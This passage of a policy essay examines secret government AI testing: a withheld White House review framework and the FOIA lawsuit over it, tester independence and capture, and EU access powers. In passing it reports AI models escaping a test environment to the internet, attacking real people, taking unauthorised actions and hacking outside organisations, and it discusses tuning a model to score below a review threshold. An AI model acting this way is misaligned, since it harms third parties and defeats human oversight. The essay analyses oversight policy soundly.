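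The framework for the voluntary reviews was ready by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The executive order classifies the hacking tests but not the framework, which many people had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

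On 4 August White House staff went through the text of the AI framework with leading AI companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Uninvited companies were not told them, and neither was any allied government that wanted to know whether it could count as a trusted partner.

Some of the contents soon leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" that pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions close to the public release instead of early ones, which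 would make the results more relevant to customers but leave less time to fix problems.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. If the leaks are accurate, those developers have less to fear than a small company building a strong closed model, which might be subject to rules it has not read.

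### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. It argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without congressional oversight. That overstates the government's power in a voluntary review, but it better describes the June export controls.

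The government's first response came quickly, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest in its 132 pages (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, was involved in the discussions.

The two sides then agreed to narrow the request. Protect Democracy asked for the framework, the lists of trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies joined Gold Eagle, the programme under which the White House reportedly approves the developers' partners. On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

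With its refusal, the government sent a list that describes each withheld record without disclosing what is in it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the 30 records, which run to 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Description | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | The framework, dated 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privileged advice or deliberation |
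| 1 | 7 | A draft executive order of 24 May, given as the record on legal authority | Privileged advice or deliberation |
| 28 | 46 | Emails and one Commerce Department letter telling developers which partners could have early access | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The list confirms that officials wrote to developers to identify partners they had cleared for early access, which the government had not shown in public. This supports CNBC's report that the White House was approving the companies' lists. The earliest message is dated 25 June, a day before Anthropic says Mythos 5 was approved for a set of American organisations.

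The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because FOIA's national security exemption protects only classified information. The government may have classified the framework later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. If the text was already classified on 4 August, everyone at the White House meeting should have had a security clearance. None of the records describes the terms for joining Gold Eagle. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's grounds are valid.

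### CAISI's new reporting line

In October the White House began to take closer control of CAISI's leadership. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to a Commerce Department official, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing in June.

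A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. This is plausible because the executive order had divided the work among several agencies, and CAISI had lost two directors since April. The office might also gain influence and money from being closer to the president, as some people told the Associated Press.

On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried the agency's report that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources were two former government officials. Critics feared that the White House might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry, but gave no example of it doing so.

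An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to detect. If a director formally answers to the commerce secretary, an order to delay a report should leave a record in the department, but a telephone call from the White House may not. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that FOIA covers both Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices. However, officials that close to the president can more easily claim that their communications are privileged, and the government cited privilege in its October refusal.

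### What secrecy can protect

The best reason to withhold results is that some would help an attacker. A full account of a successful cyber test could show a criminal which model to use, how to prompt it and how much computing time to buy. AISI kept its biology findings out of the Sonnet report, and NNSA has good reason to keep its list of nuclear indicators secret.

Secrecy can also make a threshold harder to evade. Suppose the government announced that a model was covered if it solved 60% of a certain set of hacking tasks. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could then tune its model, or limit the compute budget, to score 55%.

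These arguments apply mainly to methods, tasks and exact thresholds, and much less to a headline score. They also don't fit well with what CAISI chose to publish. Four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for making Kimi K3 free to download, the two institutes announced that the model had completed the whole simulated attack once and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A criminal would find that more useful than a similar report on a closed American model, whose developer can filter its answers and ban the user's account. But a foreign spy might learn from a report on a closed model that it was worth stealing.

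Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for some of the government's refusals. The lists of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists, and anyone who wanted to steal an unreleased model would want to know which organisations had it. But many commercial secrets are temporary. A model's name and launch date stop being confidential once it is on sale, so they justify delaying a report but not withholding it permanently.

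Developers may also be more candid if they know that their failures won't appear in the press. OpenAI might have shared less about its safeguards in 2025 if AISI had planned to publish every successful attack the next day. This argument is especially strong when testing is voluntary, because a company can respond to an embarrassing report by withholding its next model. But after the critical reports of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with both institutes, and in 2025 they gave them more access to their safeguards.

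### What secrecy costs

Without published results, outsiders can't judge whether the government is testing the right things, as Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute points out in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Ibrahim adds that the public cannot see who helped to shape the framework. The three developers that commented on the draft may have improved it, or persuaded officials to make it easier for them. To tell which, outsiders would need at least the draft, the comments and the final text.

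ABC News reported a comparison between AI testing and car safety testing, in which a federal agency runs crash tests and publishes the results. The analogy is imperfect because crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash, while details of an attack on an AI model could help someone repeat it. But an AI institute could often publish a score without those details, just as a buyer can learn which car did badly without learning how to sabotage it.

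Selective publication can mislead even when every published report is accurate. Suppose an institute compares many pairs of models, one American and one Chinese, on 40 tasks per pair, and every model has a 50% chance of solving any given task. The standard error of the gap between two scores is √(2 × 0.25/40), or about 11 percentage points, so chance alone will often put one model well ahead. If the institute published only the comparisons that the American model won, the average published lead would be about nine points, although the true difference was zero. There is no evidence that CAISI selects its reports this way, but readers can't rule it out until CAISI discloses how many comparisons it made.

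Other researchers also lose a chance to find what the institutes missed. Khanna noted in his letter that in August, a few weeks after the joint report on Kimi K3, a researcher found that the model had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. Outsiders could discover this because they could run the model themselves. With a closed model, they depend much more on the developer and the institutes to tell them what happened.

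Secrecy also lets the officials who control the results favour one company or hide a failure. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that the secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" as well as for avoidable mistakes. No corruption has come to light in the framework, but the worry is reasonable in a year when the same administration punished Anthropic over its terms for military use and decided which customers could have the company's models.

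### Developers' vetoes and the government's

Some developers have power over what evaluators publish. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report in October, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose who had paid for FrontierMath, and Gray Swan hid the names of seven models when their developers asked. All three cases involved private evaluators. No developer is publicly known to have blocked a report by AISI or CAISI.

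That is weak evidence that developers lack a veto, because a successful veto might leave no trace. CAISI's agreements could require a company's consent before publication, and CAISI might avoid writing reports that it expected a partner to reject. Either would help explain why CAISI published no full report on a partner's model between December 2024 and June 2026. A shortage of staff or a preference for fixing problems privately would also help explain it.

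The evidence for a government veto is much stronger. The Wall Street Journal reported an instruction to CAISI that applied to its public model reviews in general, and members of both parties in Congress asked about it. In the lawsuit, the government refused in writing to release the framework. Cairncross or his office features in the June instruction, the September request to keep new models from AISI and the October refusal. He is now one of the two men senior CAISI staff would report to.

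The developers probably didn't order the pause. OpenAI was asking for a stronger CAISI around the time of the instruction, and a company with a veto would normally block only bad results. Developers also kept announcing good results themselves. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that same week in June, it told the public that government testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak, but CAISI published no report that could confirm or qualify this.

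## Whether dependence on developers biases the testers, and what rules could reduce it

A developer doesn't need a veto over an institute's reports if the institute is already careful not to offend it. Regulatory capture is the state in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. The argument for expecting it in AI testing has four premises:

1. The institute depends on developers for voluntary access to unreleased models.
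2. A developer can withdraw that access at little cost to itself.
3. The institute's standing rests on keeping the access.
4. Its staff will therefore soften a test or a finding that a developer might resent.

### How well the premises hold

AISI depends on developers for access to models in its best-known work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its operating model centres on getting advanced models before deployment. AISI depends on developers less for models already on sale, which it can buy, and for open-weight models, which it can download. The same is true of CAISI.

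A developer that withdraws access faces no legal penalty, but it does face practical disadvantages. The companies that bypassed AISI in early 2024 suffered no penalty. When Anthropic left the institute out in September 2026, the press noticed within days, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) connected the decision to a wider worry about openness. A developer that withdraws also loses free adversarial testing by experts. A company in a hurry could accept these disadvantages, so the second premise is mostly true for Britain. In the United States, a company that refused CAISI would have to consider whether the Commerce Department might use its export powers again.

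There is little evidence on the third premise. The Treasury announced more money for AISI in October 2026, so AISI kept the government's support through a few weeks without new American models, but it might lose that support if it went a year without them.

The fourth premise matters most, and much of the public record counts against it. In 2024 both institutes reported that known jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet. In August 2026 AISI publicly disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real people, a week after discovering it. The best test of the premise came that October, when AISI had just regained access to unreleased models and so had a strong reason to be polite. Twelve days after the news that its access had been restored, it published its damaging study of Mythos 5, and it declined to credit Anthropic's training for the better behaviour of newer Claude models.

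This is decent evidence, but it comes from cases too large to hide. Suppose an institute expects to test ten more models from one developer and thinks a harsh report would add five percentage points to the chance of losing them all. On average, the institute would lose half a test by publishing the report (0.05 × 10). Any responsible official would accept that loss to warn the public about an agent that attacks strangers, but might not accept it to keep the word "serious" in a paragraph about a minor flaw. If the pressure works at all, it probably affects wording, timing and small findings, and outsiders would need the drafts to detect it.

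### Whether a developer has ever punished an institute

No developer is publicly known to have cut off AISI or CAISI in retaliation for a finding. The nearest candidate is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1, which came about a month after AISI's report on the July incident. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but most of the other evidence points against it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken unauthorised actions in the same test, and OpenAI still gave AISI its next model. Politico's later reporting suggests the White House was behind Anthropic's decision. Anthropic also shared evidence about the incident with AISI, which it would be unlikely to do if it were punishing the institute. By 23 October, AISI had obtained Mythos 5.1 and published results from 300 runs of it.

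The institutes have published several harsh reports, and the developers kept cooperating afterwards. The absence of punishment alone could mean that the institutes were avoiding criticism of developers for fear of punishment, but then there would be few harsh reports. The clearest known interference with AISI's access came from a government.

### Shared assumptions

Testers could also go easy on developers without being pressured or dishonest. People who design a test together for months may come to agree about which risks are serious and what counts as a failure. A leaked draft could reveal that an official found a problem and left it out under pressure, but it would not reveal this kind of bias, because an official who shares the developer's assumptions never looks for the problem.

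The testers could be biased toward the developers, because AISI employs former developer staff and the 2025 safeguard tests involved months of close work with the companies. But Anthropic says the institutes challenged some of its assumptions.

It is very hard to show that any of this has biased a result, because that would require a case where both sides overlooked a risk and a third party noticed it. The July incident comes close, because everyone involved seems to have treated the exercise only as a measurement of hacking skill. But AISI says this happened because it had carried over a judgement from weaker models, and a tester with no ties to industry could do the same.

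Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes the same difficulty from a regulator's side. What "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing are all choices, but nobody requires developers to disclose them as choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy, a common list of such decisions, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. This would cost a regulator little to introduce, but a developer can fill in a form about its assumptions without noticing the important ones.

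### The government's own reasons to mute findings

Even if no developer could influence an institute, it would still answer to ministers or the White House. The clearest example is the US publication halt of 2026, which came from officials.

Britain also has incentives that could bias its testers, though they are milder. A damaging report could embarrass a minister who has just announced a partnership with the company, and AISI now works close to the officials who promote AI. So far these ties haven't stopped AISI from publishing. It released its report on Mythos 5 about 18 months after the government signed a memorandum with Anthropic, and an unflattering evaluation of GPT-6 Astra 14 months after the government signed one with OpenAI. A government that uses a model to run public services also has a customer's reason to learn the model's faults, though it may prefer to learn them privately.

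A government can have the opposite bias too. An official who wants more money for testing or stricter laws benefits from an alarming result. The American government also has reasons to publicize the failings of Chinese models. Because political control can bias findings in either direction, the bias is hard to correct for.

### What a tester would lose by keeping its distance

The best reply to the capture argument is that the knowledge testers gain by working with developers may outweigh a slight loss of independence. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards or explain why it keeps failing at the same step of a task. Tech Policy Press notes that researchers without a relationship with the developers often cannot get full access to models and training data.

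Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a model has 100 weaknesses. A tester with the developer's help finds 80 of them, while an outsider finds 40 and publishes them all. The assisted tester would have to suppress more than half of its findings before the public learned less from it than from the outsider. Even then, the developer could fix all 80.

That is a strong case for cooperation, but it gives every weakness equal weight. A biased tester would suppress the findings that hurt the developer most, and those may well be the ones the public most needs. The argument also doesn't justify letting the developer see the questions in advance or approve the report. A tester needs the model, the documentation and some of the engineers' time, and the developer can provide all of these without having either power.

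### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing could choose those employees itself. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. MCAS could act on a single faulty sensor, and it did so on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

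*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House of Representatives transportation committee, 2020) gives evidence from aviation for each of the three worries about AI testers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did work on the FAA's behalf reported possible undue pressure. FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request, which suggests that the managers had adopted the company's view. Both the FAA and Boeing also knew that Boeing was racing to catch up with Airbus, its European rival.

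The comparison fails in an important way, because Boeing's own employees approved parts of the design on the government's behalf, whereas AISI and CAISI staff run their own tests and approve nothing. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer that judges its model against its own safety framework, but no regulator has delegated approval to it, because none has that power. After an air crash, investigators with legal powers can also examine the wreckage, while a bad AI evaluation may never be discovered.

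The precedent is more worrying for reformers because the FAA had more legal power than AI testers do. It could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, and Boeing could not have sold the plane without the certificate. The FAA was still captured, partly because it relied on Boeing to tell it what had changed. AI testers have the same weakness, since they may examine an early version of a model and hear little about how the developer changed it afterwards.

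After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress continued to let manufacturers' employees do certification work for the FAA. A law of December 2020 gave the FAA more say over which employees do this work, protected them from interference and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Lawmakers evidently thought the FAA could not do without Boeing's engineers, so they tried to protect the engineers' judgement instead of ending delegation.

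### Europe's powers to demand a model

Legal powers are the most direct way to reduce testers' dependence on developers, because a developer cannot threaten to withdraw what the law requires it to supply. The European Union has had such powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is obeying the law, if requests for information have not settled the matter, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The fine for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

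The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out practical terms that the British and American agreements omit or keep secret. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and access to the computers that host it. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The developer must not weaken the version it supplies. The Commission can also require it to turn off logging of the testers' activity, which would help keep test questions secret. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before finishing its investigation if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law.

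The regulation also covers outside experts. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract counts against an expert but does not automatically disqualify them. The Commission must also consider whether it has hired the expert before, a sensible precaution against testers who depend on the government.

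The Commission consulted on a draft in April, which gave developers some warning. The industry association CCIA Europe (2026) asked for significant improvements, while the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, supported the broad access powers.

By late 2026 the AI Office had formally requested information from developers but, as far as is publicly known, had not forced any of them to hand over a model. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received some of these requests after their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it had found the documents insufficient. The formal requests could lead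 to an evaluation, since poor answers are one of the two grounds for opening one.

The AI Act may not cover models before their release, when AISI does its most valuable work. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could demand any model on sale in Europe but could only request one that its developer was still testing. However, the emergency power to keep a model off the market suggests that the Commission expects to act before a release in at least some cases. A court may have to settle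 how this power fits with the exemption.

The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. AISI has about three times as many technical staff, though it has no power to demand anything. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030 and adds that few outside evaluators are qualified to help. The AI Office is developing a way to score these evaluators on skill and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed it in July. A strict standard would leave even fewer evaluators eligible.

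Compulsion could also make developers less forthcoming. A company that fears a fine will have its lawyers answer only the questions asked. The European Commission seems aware of this. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice" and keeps its legal powers for cases where dialogue fails. That seems the right order, but it brings back some of the closeness that the powers were supposed to make unnecessary. A Hungarian proposal, which Martino Lena mentions, would go further and put EU safety teams inside the developers' offices. The teams would learn a great deal there, but daily contact with the people they were checking could also bias them.

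Employee-level access also creates a security risk, because spies can target each new person who can reach a model's weights. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* treats the tension between useful evaluation and model security as a central problem.

### What a British law could do

Parliament could give AISI a right of access to models by making testing a condition of selling them in Britain. Such a law would be less effective at obtaining an American model if the White House wanted to keep it in the United States, as happened in September. A developer facing both governments would probably obey Washington, so British users would get the model late.

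Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They propose that it support British companies that test AI systems, with the national accreditation service certifying those that meet a high standard, and that it lead research on subjects such as tracing what agents do. This would weaken the third premise of the capture argument, because an institute with other valuable work has less to lose if it loses access. They warn that the extra work could overstretch the technical staff. Supporting the testing companies could also create a new conflict of interest, since an institute that promotes an industry may be slow to say that its tests are poor.

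### Secret tasks, publication dates and separate teams

Some reforms need no new law. Held-out tests limit a developer's influence over the design, but they do nothing about a timid report.

The main cost is writing new tasks. AISI used 32 private cyber challenges in 2024. If it tested ten models a year and used each private task only once, it would need 320 new ones. At a week's work per task, writing them would occupy about seven people full-time. AISI could probably afford that, but if CAISI hired the same team at an assumed $200,000 per person, cyber tasks alone would take a seventh of its budget.

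Agreeing publication rights in advance addresses the worry about pressure, because the parties decide before anyone knows whether the results are embarrassing. An agreement could say that the institute will publish its main scores within 30 days of a model's release. The developer could correct errors and ask the institute to remove details that would help an attacker, and the institute would disclose the number of removals in its report. A missing report would then be a warning sign, whereas now it could have many explanations.

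Developers might refuse to sign such an agreement, or might share less about their weaknesses after signing. The agreement also would not stop a government from withholding findings unless a law gave the institute's director the right to publish them. Even then, a director who depended on the government for reappointment might hesitate to use that right.

Having one team advise the developer and another grade its model, as suggested earlier for safeguard tests, would counter shared assumptions. The advisers could give the graders the documentation they need to run the model properly, but the graders would write the report and would not discuss their attacks with the developer until they had recorded the result.

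This would require more staff, and the graders would waste some of their time rediscovering what their colleagues already knew. It would be hard to do in an office as small as CAISI. The benefit would also be limited if both teams came from the same few companies and expected to return to them. Still, it may be the most useful change AISI could make without waiting for Parliament, because it would add an independent check while preserving the close work with developers.

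### Proposals for Executive Order 14409

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the American review of models with advanced hacking skills. The federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake.

The federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. The government pays for these centres and restricts their other work, so they don't need the developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares its proposal with FedRAMP, the scheme for approving cloud services for government use. The proposal would improve on FedRAMP in one respect, because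 cloud companies in FedRAMP generally hire their own assessors, the arrangement that went wrong with Gujarat's pollution auditors.

The proposal addresses the concern that developers influence the testers well, but it is weaker on government influence, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors and the NSA is part of that department. This could matter because an assessor can hardly evaluate a model it is afraid to use, and the department's dispute with Anthropic left some federally funded laboratories unsure whether they could use Claude.

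The federation accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, qualified staff and defence contracts. Time may be a tighter limit than money. If handing a model to the assessors and reviewing their report took ten of the 30 days allowed, a third of the testing time would be lost.

The other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. A power company could then see why it had been refused early access when a competitor had received it, and officials would find it harder to reward friends. The criteria would have to be fairly general, because a spy could use a precise list to learn which kinds of organisation hold unreleased models. General criteria would leave officials with much of their current discretion.
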